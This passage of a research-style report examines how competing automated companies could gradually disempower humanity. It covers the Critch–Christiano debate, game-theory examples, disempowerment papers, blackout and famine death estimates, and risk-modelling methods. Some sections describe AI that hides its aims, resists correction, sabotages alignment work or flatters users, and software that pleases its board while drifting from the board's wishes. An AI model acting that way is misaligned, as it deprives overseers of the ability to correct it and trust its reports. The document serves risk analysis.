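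However, several stories with the same ending are weak evidence that the process is robust, because one writer chose all the endings. Every version assumes that competition keeps rewarding less human control and that no government or alliance stops the process in time. The fastest version also assumes that each factory builds five more every day. The number of factories would then double about every nine hours, whereas most of Binder's estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated economy are a year or more. Critch takes no position on how fast the story could happen, and the slower versions don't depend on such factories.

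### Why would aligned companies abandon their owners?

Commenting on the post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the companies' software is simply misaligned. Software that served its owners would not leave them without water, so the story seemed to illustrate the usual problem of getting one AI to do what one user wants. Kosoy agreed that several aligned systems might cause damage together, for instance by overusing a shared resource, and that they might have to compete with misaligned rivals. But the story did not show either of these happening.

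Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed and asked which decisions by an aligned manager do the harm. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the others and produce about as efficiently as possible, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If all the machines aim to benefit shareholders, he asked, how does that aim disappear? If food is desperately short, why don't they work as hard to secure it as they do to build factories? Why doesn't an aligned chief executive explain to the board what is happening?

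Critch answered that the board gives the harmful order. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without meeting first. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree, and competition law may make agreement harder. Meanwhile, the companies' systems do reach agreements, more easily on simple aims, such as production, than on complicated ones, such as protecting human values.

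Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree, so small shortfalls can add up. Suppose an honest AI offers to build a company a more profitable successor, and says the successor has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. If 20 companies accept such an offer and the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 successors are aligned is about 12 per cent.

Christiano replied that software that satisfies a board with each decision, while drifting further from what the board really wants, is a standard example of misalignment. He also doubted that companies devoted to production would cooperate better than the societies around them. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors, he argued, would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but did not work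 out an example.

Kosoy and Christiano show that competition between aligned companies isn't enough to produce the scenario's ending. Something also has to break the connection between a company and its owners. Critch describes a plausible way for that connection to weaken gradually, without anyone intending harm. Whether the resulting software counts as misaligned is partly a matter of definition. It is harder to explain why owners would let the process continue until it threatened their lives, and Critch's explanation depends on their failure to bargain.

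Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. Managers who raise the share price, as investors ask, can still make their investors' lives worse, for example by poisoning the river those investors drink from. This mechanism is more familiar than Critch's, and governments already restrict it with pollution laws.

### A game between two companies

A small game illustrates the bargaining failure. Two steelworks each choose to be careful, with people checking the software's decisions, or fast, without the checks. The table uses invented numbers to show one steelworks' yearly profit in millions of dollars, and the other faces the same choice.

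| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 10 | 2 |
| **Company is fast** | 12 | 5 |

Each company earns more by going fast, whether its rival is careful (12 instead of 10) or also goes fast (5 instead of 2). Both therefore go fast and earn 5, although each would earn 10 if both were careful. An AI adviser that served either company perfectly would still recommend going fast if it could change only that company's choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it supports Critch's point that serving each owner well can leave every owner worse off.

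A binding agreement would solve the problem. The companies could then only both be careful or both be fast, so both would sign. A tax on going fast also works if it is more than $3 million, since being careful is then better whatever the other company does. With a tax between $2 million and $3 million, each company does best by copying the other, so they might both be careful or both be fast.

A slower rival only partly removes the company's incentive to drop the checks. If the rival can't go fast at all, the company no longer risks ending up with $2 million, but it can still raise its profit from $10 million to $12 million by dropping them. A tax of just over $2 million on dropping the checks would be enough to stop it.

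Companies that compete year after year may not need a tax to keep them careful. Suppose each of two companies stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast permanently. The company that goes fast first gains 2 that year and loses 5 in every later year. Staying careful is therefore the better choice if the chance of competing for another year is always above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. But this fails if a company can hide what it is doing, or if one fast year is enough to bankrupt its rival.

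The losses in this game are far from catastrophic. If two fast companies would instead destroy each other, a company with a fast rival would rather be careful and earn 2. This restraint weakens when there are many companies, because each bears only a small part of the harm it does. Suppose going fast earns a company 3 and does 10 of harm, shared equally among all the companies. With three companies, each would bear about 3.3 of its own harm, more than the 3 it would earn, so none goes fast. With four, each bears only 2.5, so all four go fast and each ends up 7 worse off than if none had.

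### What it costs to keep people alive

Critch's story also requires looking after people to be so expensive that those who do it are outcompeted. Christiano thought the cost was far too low for that. In his example, investors save 99 per cent of their income on average, but one person saves only 95 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it has fallen by about half, or by about 31 per cent if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate.

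The one-industry economy from the discussion of closure gives a similar result. It grows by 75.3 per cent a year if people consume nothing. The table compares it with otherwise identical economies that set aside some of the surplus for people. For simplicity, new machinery starts work at the end of each year.

| Share of surplus that people consume | Yearly growth | Relative size, after ten years, of a rival that consumes nothing |
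|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.5% | 1.05 times as large |
| 10% | 67.0% | 1.6 times as large |
| 50% | 33.7% | 15 times as large |

A society that spends half its surplus on people would soon fall far behind a ruthless rival, but one that spends 1 per cent would barely fall behind. That 1 per cent would also buy more as output grows. Christiano's argument is therefore strong for anything that industry can make in larger quantities.

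It is weaker for land, which industry can't multiply. If people's wealth grew 100-fold while the price of land grew 10,000-fold, they could buy only a hundredth as much land as before. Christiano considered whether a liveable environment could become very expensive relative to the economy, and found no version of this plausible. People who already own farmland also don't have to sell it, as long as the courts still protect their ownership.

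Critch agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run, but worried about the early years. Part of one society might drop every aim except efficiency and grow a little faster, and a rival society might then copy it to keep up. Each step would be too small to alarm the leaders on either side. Christiano asked why a group focused only on efficiency would outcompete people who care about human welfare and also invest heavily, and their exchange did not settle the question.

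### Slow markets and strong governments

Real markets are also less efficient than the story requires. One reader who recommends Critch's post objected that, in its story, a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. Driverless trucks, for example, have worked at some mines for well over a decade, but a typical mine still has drivers.

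Inefficiency delays the process but may not stop it. A mine with human drivers can survive while ore prices are high and close when they fall. The delay is valuable if governments use it to write rules, and the researcher Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that they would. In 2021 the United States produced over $20 trillion and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. Countries this powerful regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that an uncontrolled race was likely to kill them too, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement.

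Shulman granted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch's personal estimate, made without a model, was a chance of at least 10 per cent that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until it caused human extinction. They disagree partly about how many parties have to agree. A handful of governments resembles the game with three companies, while thousands of firms that can move abroad resemble the game with many companies.

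### From the ascended economy to gradual disempowerment

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a similar future in 2016 and called it the *ascended economy*. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, its workers, inventor and chief executive have human reasons for working there, and a parent uses one of the cars to drive a child to football practice. The company then replaces its staff with robots and algorithms. Later, its lenders and shareholders are automated institutions too, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, with output still rising but no longer serving any people.

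Alexander's version emphasizes who the customers are. A battery maker that sells to parents has to provide what parents want, even if no person works there, but one that sells only to mines and trucking firms doesn't. However, the scenario also requires human shareholders to lose their claim on the company, and Christiano's question about how that would happen applies here too.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the idea from the economy to culture and government. They argue that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers, and a culture that left its followers unable to work would eventually have died out. If AI can do the work, these institutions can carry on without most people and lose one of their main reasons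 to look after them. For example, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens.

The losses can also reinforce each other. People with less income have less influence over politicians, who may then pass laws that speed up automation. AI-written media may also persuade people that this automation is progress. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

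Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that people who lose their wages would still have an income if they owned the machines that do all the work. AI advisers could invest that income for them, and governments could tax whatever the AIs earn. Wealthy people would also decide which culture sells. Because ownership is very unequal, Davidson expects power to concentrate in a few hands, but finds it hard to see how presidents and company heads with honest AI advisers would lose power too. A world run by a few people, however bad for everyone else, would count as a global catastrophe under the definition used here only if it also led to mass death.

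Kulveit answered that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces the rules, so people would depend on that state for their whole income. A reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Formal ownership may also give people little control. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, as they did in the Middle Ages, but the king no longer decides how to spend the money.

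Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power gently. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after trying to rule against Parliament. If AI systems took power in the same way, people would notice. This weakens the comparison with a slow, peaceful drift, though writers did persuade some aristocrats to give up privileges.

Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the theory. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them the truth, and many come to believe that it is right for AI to replace humanity. Governments want a treaty, but each would have to let a rival's AI inspect its systems, and none trusts the inspector. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still guessed that, if researchers had solved alignment,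 a loss of power by all humans would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback loops that make things worse but none that slow the process down. People in these scenarios slide towards disaster with little organised opposition. Jedlička expects conflict instead, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social break, much as a rumour can bring down a healthy bank. This is a good reason to doubt any smooth projection, including an optimistic one. Opposition is more likely to succeed early, while a strike by technicians can still stop the machines.

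*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how individuals use language models in practice and distinguishes disempowerment in a particular situation, such as when an assistant distorts someone's picture of reality, from the permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Deferring to an AI isn't necessarily harmful. According to the study, people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with AI alone. If so, companies whose staff work without AI would lose out first, and most of the companies that beat them would still employ people for a while. Conversations with an assistant provide little evidence about what boards and governments will do later.

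### If the story needs misaligned parts

If Kosoy and Christiano are right, the production web can end in extinction only if some of the companies' software is misaligned. That software could still be dangerous without anyone having designed it to be. Suppose a purchasing program learns to buy as much as possible because its training rewarded high output, and its owner keeps it because profits are good. The program has a defect, like CrowdStrike's faulty update, but competition and links between companies would cause most of the damage.

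If the programs hide their aims and resist correction, people would face the more familiar danger of an AI takeover, which could happen even if the economy were not closely linked. Davidson doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long, because fairly well-aligned AI could help researchers improve alignment within a few years, while badly misaligned AI would sabotage the work. But Davidson also accepts that alignment might get harder as AI and its tasks become more complex, in which case moderate defects could persist.

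A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that *corrigible* AI, which roughly means AI that lets people correct it and helps them do so, would solve this problem. It would help an owner who wants to change course, but the boards in Critch's story could correct their software at the start and chose speed because their rivals had. They would also need an agreement or a law that let them slow down without falling behind those rivals.

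## How a stoppage could become mass death

People already depend on industry for food, water, medicine and warmth, so they could die if supplies failed, even before anything like the production web exists. The death toll would depend on how many people lose a vital supply, how long they go without it, and whether anything replaces it. No industrial disruption has come near killing a tenth of humanity, and the largest blackouts on record help to explain why.

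### India, Texas and Puerto Rico

The blackout that affected the most people was short. India's northern grid collapsed at 02:33 on 30 July 2012 and was not fully restored until 16:00. At 13:00 the next day it collapsed again, along with the eastern and north-eastern grids. DW's *Power in India restored after worst blackout in history* (2012) put the number of people without power at 620 million, although roughly half of them may have had no electricity supply before the blackout. According to the official Enquiry Committee (2012), most of the system was working again after the second collapse within about five hours in the north, eight in the east and two in the north-east.

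Most people had something to fall back on for the length of India's blackout. Hospitals started their generators, according to Scientific American's *Why India Just Suffered the World's Biggest Blackout*, and World Nuclear News' *Blackout a wake-up call for India* reported that essential services had power again after two and a half hours. More than 250 coal miners were trapped underground, but all of them got out, according to IBTimes UK's *India Blackout*. The neighbouring western and southern grids kept working. Even so, the Enquiry Committee criticised some power plants for taking far too long to start after start-up power reached them.

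Nobody seems to have published a count of excess deaths from India's blackouts, meaning deaths above the number expected for the time of year. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal offers a rough guide, since it lasted about ten hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain on that day and the next two, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal, and none in Spain over the whole week, possibly because some very frail people had died only a few days early. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 for Spain, with an interval that included zero. The estimate of 167 is just under four deaths per million people in Spain. At that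 rate, India's second blackout would have killed about 2,300.

Texas had a longer blackout in February 2021, during severe cold. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes how failures in the gas and electricity systems made each other worse. Gas wells froze or lost power, which left power plants short of fuel. The grid operator then had to disconnect customers, including some gas facilities that supplied the power plants. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average. At one point operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 megawatts of generation from tripping, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

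More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Pipes burst and water pumps stopped, and over 14 million people had to boil their tap water. Texas could import little more than 1,000 megawatts from its neighbours, while the grid to its east imported nearly 13,000 at the peak. The crisis ended mainly because the weather warmed and gas began to flow again.

Texas's final count for the 2021 winter storm was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022) lists 161 from hypothermia, 19 from carbon monoxide, and 25 from existing illnesses that worsened, for example when dialysis or oxygen stopped. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that the count includes people who later died of their injuries and bodies found during repairs. The count may still be too low. KUT (2021) reported a BuzzFeed News analysis that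 estimated 702 excess deaths in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978. Neighbouring states that had the storm but not the widespread outages showed no similar jump in deaths, which suggests that the outages caused many of the deaths in Texas.

Puerto Rico had the longest blackout. Hurricane Maria struck on 20 September 2017, and all 3.3 million residents lost power. Reconnecting everyone whose building was safe took about 11 months, according to *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The average resident went 84 days without electricity, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that after a month only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again, and about half of residents had lost water and sanitation services.

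The first official death toll from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018 after allowing for the many people who had left the island, and 1,191 without that allowance. A household survey by Harvard researchers found a 62 per cent rise in the death rate, with a confidence interval from 11 to 114 per cent. Most of the dead had ordinary diseases. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared death certificates with those of a year earlier and found that the risk of dying from sepsis had risen by 43 per cent and from diabetes by 15 per cent, while cancer deaths had hardly changed.

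Outside help ended this blackout. The island's electricity company was insolvent, so the US Army Corps of Engineers led the federal repair work, and the government had committed about $3.2 billion by July 2018. Some dialysis centres brought in generators and water filters from the mainland.

| Blackout | People without power | How long | Deaths | Deaths per million people without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
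| India, 31 July 2012 | up to 620 million | mostly 2 to 8 hours | no reliable count | unknown |
| Spain, 2025 | about 45 million | about 10 hours | 167 | 4 |
| Texas, 2021 | 4.5 million | up to 4 days | 246 to 702 | 55 to 156 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | 2,975 | 900 |
| A global catastrophe | everyone | | 800 million | 100,000 |

The figures for Texas and Puerto Rico include people killed by the storms themselves. At Puerto Rico's death rate, about 7 million people would die worldwide, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. But this comparison assumes that everyone would receive the kind of help Puerto Rico received from the mainland, and in a worldwide stoppage no unaffected region could send it.

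### What runs out first

How long people can wait for help depends on what they have nearby. The figures below are rough and vary a good deal between countries.

| Supply | Usual stock | Survival without it | What a restart needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piped water | about a day in tanks and towers | about three days, unless there is a well or river | power, pumps and chlorine |
| Heat | hours in an electrically heated house, weeks with a full woodpile | hours to days in severe cold | power or gas |
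| Medicine | weeks to a few months | days without insulin, years without some other drugs | factories, clean water and cold transport |
| Food | days in shops, a week or two at home, three or four months in world grain stocks | about two months | fuel and transport, then fertiliser and a growing season |

The water supply fails first, but people rarely die of thirst when the taps run dry, because they drink from rivers and ponds. The danger then is disease, which spreads over weeks. People can also improvise heat, though this carries some risk. In Texas, 19 people died of carbon monoxide poisoning and ten died in fires.

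Losing medicine would kill many people, but fewer than the threshold of 800 million, a tenth of humanity. Roughly 9 million people have type 1 diabetes, 4 million are on dialysis, and 30 million take drugs for HIV. If all of them died, the total would be about a twentieth of the threshold. More people would die of infections without antibiotics, but over years. Food is the only one of the four whose loss could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity by itself.

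Some repairs depend on the same industries that have failed. Waterworks need chlorine, which factories make by passing a strong electric current through salt water. A water company with a broken pump may need a new gear, and the gear factory may need steel from a plant that has no power. Large transformers are even harder to replace, because manufacturers build many of them to order, which takes 12 to 24 months even when every supplier is working.

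### Farming without industry

David Denkenberger and colleagues at the non-profit Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) study how to feed people after a worldwide loss of industry. ALLFED concentrates on events that could cut the world's calorie output by 5 per cent. This threshold is much lower than the death of a tenth of humanity, since a 5 per cent loss need not kill anyone if people share the remaining food.

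*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how a global loss of electricity would affect yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. It uses data on how yields around the world vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. It then reduces these inputs to what would remain without electricity.

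In the first year, farmers still have stocks. The world holds about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so tractors can keep running if governments reserve the diesel for them. Fertiliser use falls by about 90 per cent and electric irrigation pumps stop. Yield losses range from 15 per cent for soybeans to 37 per cent for wheat. Once the stocks have gone, they range from 35 per cent for rice to 48 per cent for wheat and maize. North America and Oceania lose the most, and Africa, where farms use the fewest industrial inputs, loses the least.

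The study optimistically assumes that trucks still deliver at least some supplies to farms and some food to people, and that people slaughter most livestock, eat an almost vegan diet and keep one head of cattle for every five hectares to pull ploughs. Moersdorf and colleagues also had to leave out the effect of modern seed varieties, so they probably underestimate the losses. Their method can't always separate correlation from cause. For rice, it predicts that yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides, which is hard to believe.

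*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) reached a more optimistic conclusion, that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over. But that estimate covers how much food people could grow, and people in cities would have to survive until the harvest. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) also covers food delivery. It uses a model that links the electric grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, which was checked against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. In the model, fair distribution might prevent famine after a cyberattack on the American grid, but famine could be widespread if a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere damaged the grid and recovery took a year.

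### What it would take to kill a tenth of humanity

A simple estimate uses the same three quantities as the blackouts:

deaths = *N* × *u* × *m*

The number of deaths is *N* × *u* × *m*, where *N* is the number of people who lose their food supply, *u* is the share of them who get no replacement, and *m* is the share of those without a replacement who die before the supply returns. Suppose 4 billion people depend on food from far away, automated freight stops everywhere, and homes and shops hold enough food for two weeks. After eight more weeks with almost nothing to eat, half of those without a replacement have died, so *m* is 0.5. For deaths to reach 800 million, *u* must be 0.4, which means 1.6 billion people would have to go without relief for ten weeks.

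Keeping those people alive would take little transport. Each needs about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so together they need roughly a million tonnes a day, or about 40,000 loads for 25-tonne trucks. If each round trip takes four days, delivering the grain would require about 160,000 trucks. The United States and China alone have around 10 million heavy trucks. Deliveries over the eight weeks would use about 1 per cent of the world's diesel stocks. Moving grain within cities and across oceans would require more transport and fuel, but governments would still have ample capacity to spare. The death toll could reach a tenth of humanity this quickly only if nearly all road freight failed at once, along with either the fuel supply or the authorities' ability to organise relief.

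A stoppage is very unlikely to cause mass death at present, because most trucks have a driver and work without a network. This would become more likely if future trucks had no cabs and all depended on the same few control systems. The estimate leaves out water shortages and disease, which could kill people sooner.

A slower version needs a longer stoppage but less complete failure. If today's crops supply 100 units of calories, people eat about 55 directly, by one common estimate, and most of the rest feeds animals or becomes fuel. A 48 per cent fall in every crop would leave 52 units. If 50 were enough to keep everyone alive, but animals, spoilage and hoarding took 7 of the 52, the remaining 45 would feed only nine-tenths of humanity. The threshold for mass death in this version therefore depends more on who gets the food than on how much farmers grow. Industry would have to stay down almost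 everywhere until stocks ran out and the next harvest failed to make up the difference, probably for at least 18 months.

### Poison and pollution

Linked plants could also kill people directly. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous gas, over the city. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration months earlier, and other safety equipment was out of service. Official counts of the early deaths are in the thousands, and some estimates that include later deaths reach 15,000 or more.

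Even at 15,000 deaths each, it would take more than 50,000 such leaks to kill 800 million people. A faulty update could conceivably open valves at many plants on the same day, but 1,000 leaks on the scale of Bhopal would kill 15 million people, about 2 per cent of the threshold. That would also require 1,000 plants with that much poison next to a crowded city. Relief valves and other mechanical protection should keep working when software fails, if owners maintain them. Toxic leaks are therefore more likely to add to a disaster than to cause a global catastrophe on their own.

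Pollution already kills far more people than industrial accidents do. Outdoor air pollution contributes to roughly 4 million deaths a year, and at that rate it would take 200 years to reach 800 million. If industry grew tenfold and stayed as dirty, and deaths rose in proportion, it would take 20 years. This is a poor forecast, because richer countries have usually cleaned up their air as they grew, but it shows that slow harm could matter in an economy that doubles every two or three years, particularly if people could no longer redirect it. That happens in the production web story, where machines use up farmland and water.

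### Several crises at once

A catastrophe might also come from several smaller harms that make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could bring cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment at the same time. Some of these harms would weaken society's ability to deal with the others. During the worst of the Covid pandemic, for example, British hospitals had little capacity left to treat other illnesses. Disinformation could similarly weaken the response to a shortage if people stopped believing official instructions about where to find food or water.

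In the estimate above, this would mainly raise *u*, because relief would reach fewer people, and *m*, because repairs would take longer. Puerto Rico had a similar combination without any AI. Its insolvent electricity company had cancelled its tree-trimming programme, which worsened the hurricane's damage, and then lacked the means to repair the grid.

Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, and argues only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate. One crisis can make people better prepared for the next, and Bales accepts that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation. Bales defines *catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if it killed few people. The argument therefore supports the possibility of a permanent loss of human control more directly than the possibility of mass death.

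The main counterargument is that the world has many separate regions and that people improvise. In 2012, two of India's five regional grids kept working when the other three failed. If industry were lost globally, African farms would lose less than American ones. People without electricity can still boil river water, share a heated room, eat animal feed or walk to a place that has food. The death rates in the table above are low partly because millions of people did such things.

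Separation and improvisation both have limits. Separating regions can stop failures from spreading, but it can also block outside help, as when Texas could import little power. Many Puerto Ricans coped by leaving for the mainland, which would not have helped if the mainland had failed too. Improvisation works best in the first days, before savings, fuel and medicine run out. Regions that share no grid may still share software, so a single fault could stop freight on several continents in the same hour. Each region could then recover separately, but it would have to start with the food, fuel and working trucks it already had.

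## How the risk is modelled, and what the models cannot tell

The estimate of deaths from a halt in freight assumed that the halt had happened. Engineers and economists have several methods for working out how a system might fail and how much damage would follow. They developed most of these methods for a single plant or a national economy, and each has problems when applied to many linked companies and their software.

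### Fault trees

*Probabilistic risk assessment* uses the failure rates of a system's parts to estimate how often a serious accident will happen. Its basic tool is the *fault tree*. An analyst starts with the accident, lists what could cause it, then lists what could cause each of those things, and stops at parts with known failure rates. If several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

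Suppose a solvent tank at the invented gear factory overflows only if the level controller fails (once in ten years), the operator misses the alarm (1 time in 10) and the overflow valve sticks (1 time in 100). The tank should then overflow about once in 10,000 years. The calculation also helps the owner choose between improvements, since halving the number of missed alarms would halve the number of overflows.

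The method became well known through the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have since run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and five have had major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only two American designs. But the three at Fukushima melted after a single tsunami, and an analyst who multiplies separate failure rates will miss such a shared cause.

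Fault trees cannot represent circular dependencies between companies. The mill may need a gear made from its own ore, for example, so the analyst has to cut the circle somewhere and ignore any effects that would have come back around it. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, also consider fault trees too rigid for disruptions that change as they spread and for people who adapt to them. Fault trees also trace accidents back to failures, but the two controllers that together made the ore bin's level swing were both working as designed.

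### Unsafe commands between working plants

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) partly for accidents like that one. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the method treats an accident as a result of inadequate control rather than a chain of broken parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing which person, program or AI agent controls each process. Next they ask how each command could become unsafe, and finally why a controller would give it in that form.

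The mill and the steelworks make a simple example. The loss to prevent is the furnaces running out of ore, and the command is "stop the mill for maintenance", which the mill's scheduling software gives. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the ways a command can be unsafe, and most of them apply here:

| Problem with the command | What happens |
|---|---|
| Missing | The mill never stops for maintenance, and a bearing fails without warning |
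| Wrong for the conditions | The mill stops for 48 hours while the steelworks holds 20 hours of ore |
| Out of order | The mill stops before the steelworks has built up extra stock |
| Lasts too long | A 48-hour stop takes 72 hours |
| Ends too soon | The mill restarts while fitters are still inside |

The analysts then ask why the software would stop the mill when the steelworks has only 20 hours of ore. Perhaps the steelworks held 60 hours of ore when engineers set the software up, and nobody has updated the figure since. The software works as programmed, the steelworks manages its stock as its owner wants, and the furnaces still run out. To prevent this, the two companies could agree that the mill begins a planned stop only after the steelworks confirms that it has enough ore to last until the mill restarts.

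STPA is good at finding problems of this kind, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that it can do so even when every component in the control loop works properly. But it produces a list of hazards and rules, without probabilities. It also takes a lot of expert labour, and companies mainly use it where lives are at stake, as in aviation. A network of 1,000 controllers has almost 500,000 pairs that might interact, too many for a team to examine by hand. STPA's steps also assume that engineers specified what each part does, so analysts have to adapt them if a controller is a neural network that learned its behaviour by trial and error.

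### Losses that pass between sectors

The *inoperability input-output model* does give numbers. Haimes and Jiang introduced it in 2001, according to *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022), by adapting Leontief's tables of what industries buy from each other. Its equation is

*q* = *Aq* + *c*

Here *q* lists the share of normal output each sector loses, *c* lists the direct losses from the original accident, and *A* describes how strongly each sector depends on the others.

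Suppose an accident directly costs the first of two sectors 10 per cent of its output. The first depends on the second with a weight of 0.4, and the second depends on the first with a weight of 0.3. Then

*q*₁ = 0.1 + 0.4*q*₂ and *q*₂ = 0.3*q*₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *q*₁ = 0.1/(1 − 0.12), or about 11.4 per cent, and *q*₂ is about 3.4 per cent. The initial 10 per cent loss in the first sector causes a 3 per cent loss in the second, which causes a further 1.2 per cent loss in the first, and so on in shrinking steps.

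The model is quick to use and includes indirect effects that experts often overlook. However, it treats every loss as proportional, which fails in a large crisis. In an example from Clavijo Mesa and colleagues, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, an accident directly disables 80 per cent of one system, and the model gives total losses of 98 per cent for that system and 59 per cent for the other. If the accident had disabled 90 per cent, the same equation would give an impossible loss of 110 per cent for the first system.

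The weights are also doubtful. *Supply- and Output-Side Extensions to the Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructures* explains that the model infers physical dependence from payments between sectors. If electricity makes up 2 per cent of a factory's costs, its weight may be tiny, even though the factory stops completely in a blackout. The standard version also starts from a fall in demand, whereas most of the accidents that matter here start with a fall in supply. Dietzenbacher and Miller argued that the model is only Leontief's ordinary one with the results expressed as percentages, according to *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023).

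Clavijo Mesa and colleagues deal with part of the problem by letting the weights change with the size of the loss. A telephone network with backup power is barely affected by a small power shortage but may fail completely in a blackout. Modellers still have to find the right weight for each level of damage, and they have little data on severe failures.

### A map of Hungarian firms

Sector averages also hide individual companies. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) used value added tax records to work out who supplied whom among 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017. They then simulated removing one firm at a time. The firm's customers produced less because they lacked its goods, its suppliers produced less because they had lost a buyer, and both effects spread until output stopped falling. A firm's *economic systemic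 risk index* is the share of the network's total output that is lost if the firm is removed and nobody replaces it.

The index was below 1 per cent for 99.8 per cent of firms, but about 23 per cent for each of 32 firms. When Diem and colleagues added up the index for every firm, these 32 accounted for 45 per cent of the total.

The largest of the 32 firms was around 10,000 times the size of the smallest, yet all had nearly the same index. About two thirds of them depended on each other so heavily that the failure of any one brought down the rest. The others were essential suppliers to this group, including small firms that would have posed little risk if they had sold to someone else. A regulator who watched only the biggest companies would therefore miss some of those whose failure would do the most damage.

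Diem and colleagues also tested whether sector data would have been enough. They compared an 18 per cent cut at every maker of electronic components with the complete failure of one such firm and a 59 per cent cut at another. All three removed the same amount of the sector's output, so they would be identical in a sector model, but they affected very different industries. Two randomly chosen firms in that sector had an 85 per cent chance of selling to no industry in common.

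The figure of 23 per cent depends on assumptions about which inputs a factory needs. If losing an input reduced a firm's output only in proportion, there would be no such group of 32 firms. If every input were essential, the group would contain 66 firms, each with an index of about 42 per cent. The main version assumes that manufacturers need goods from other physical producers but can do without services in the short term. The official classification counts road freight and software as services, so the map probably understates the harm from a halt in trucking or a failed scheduling program.

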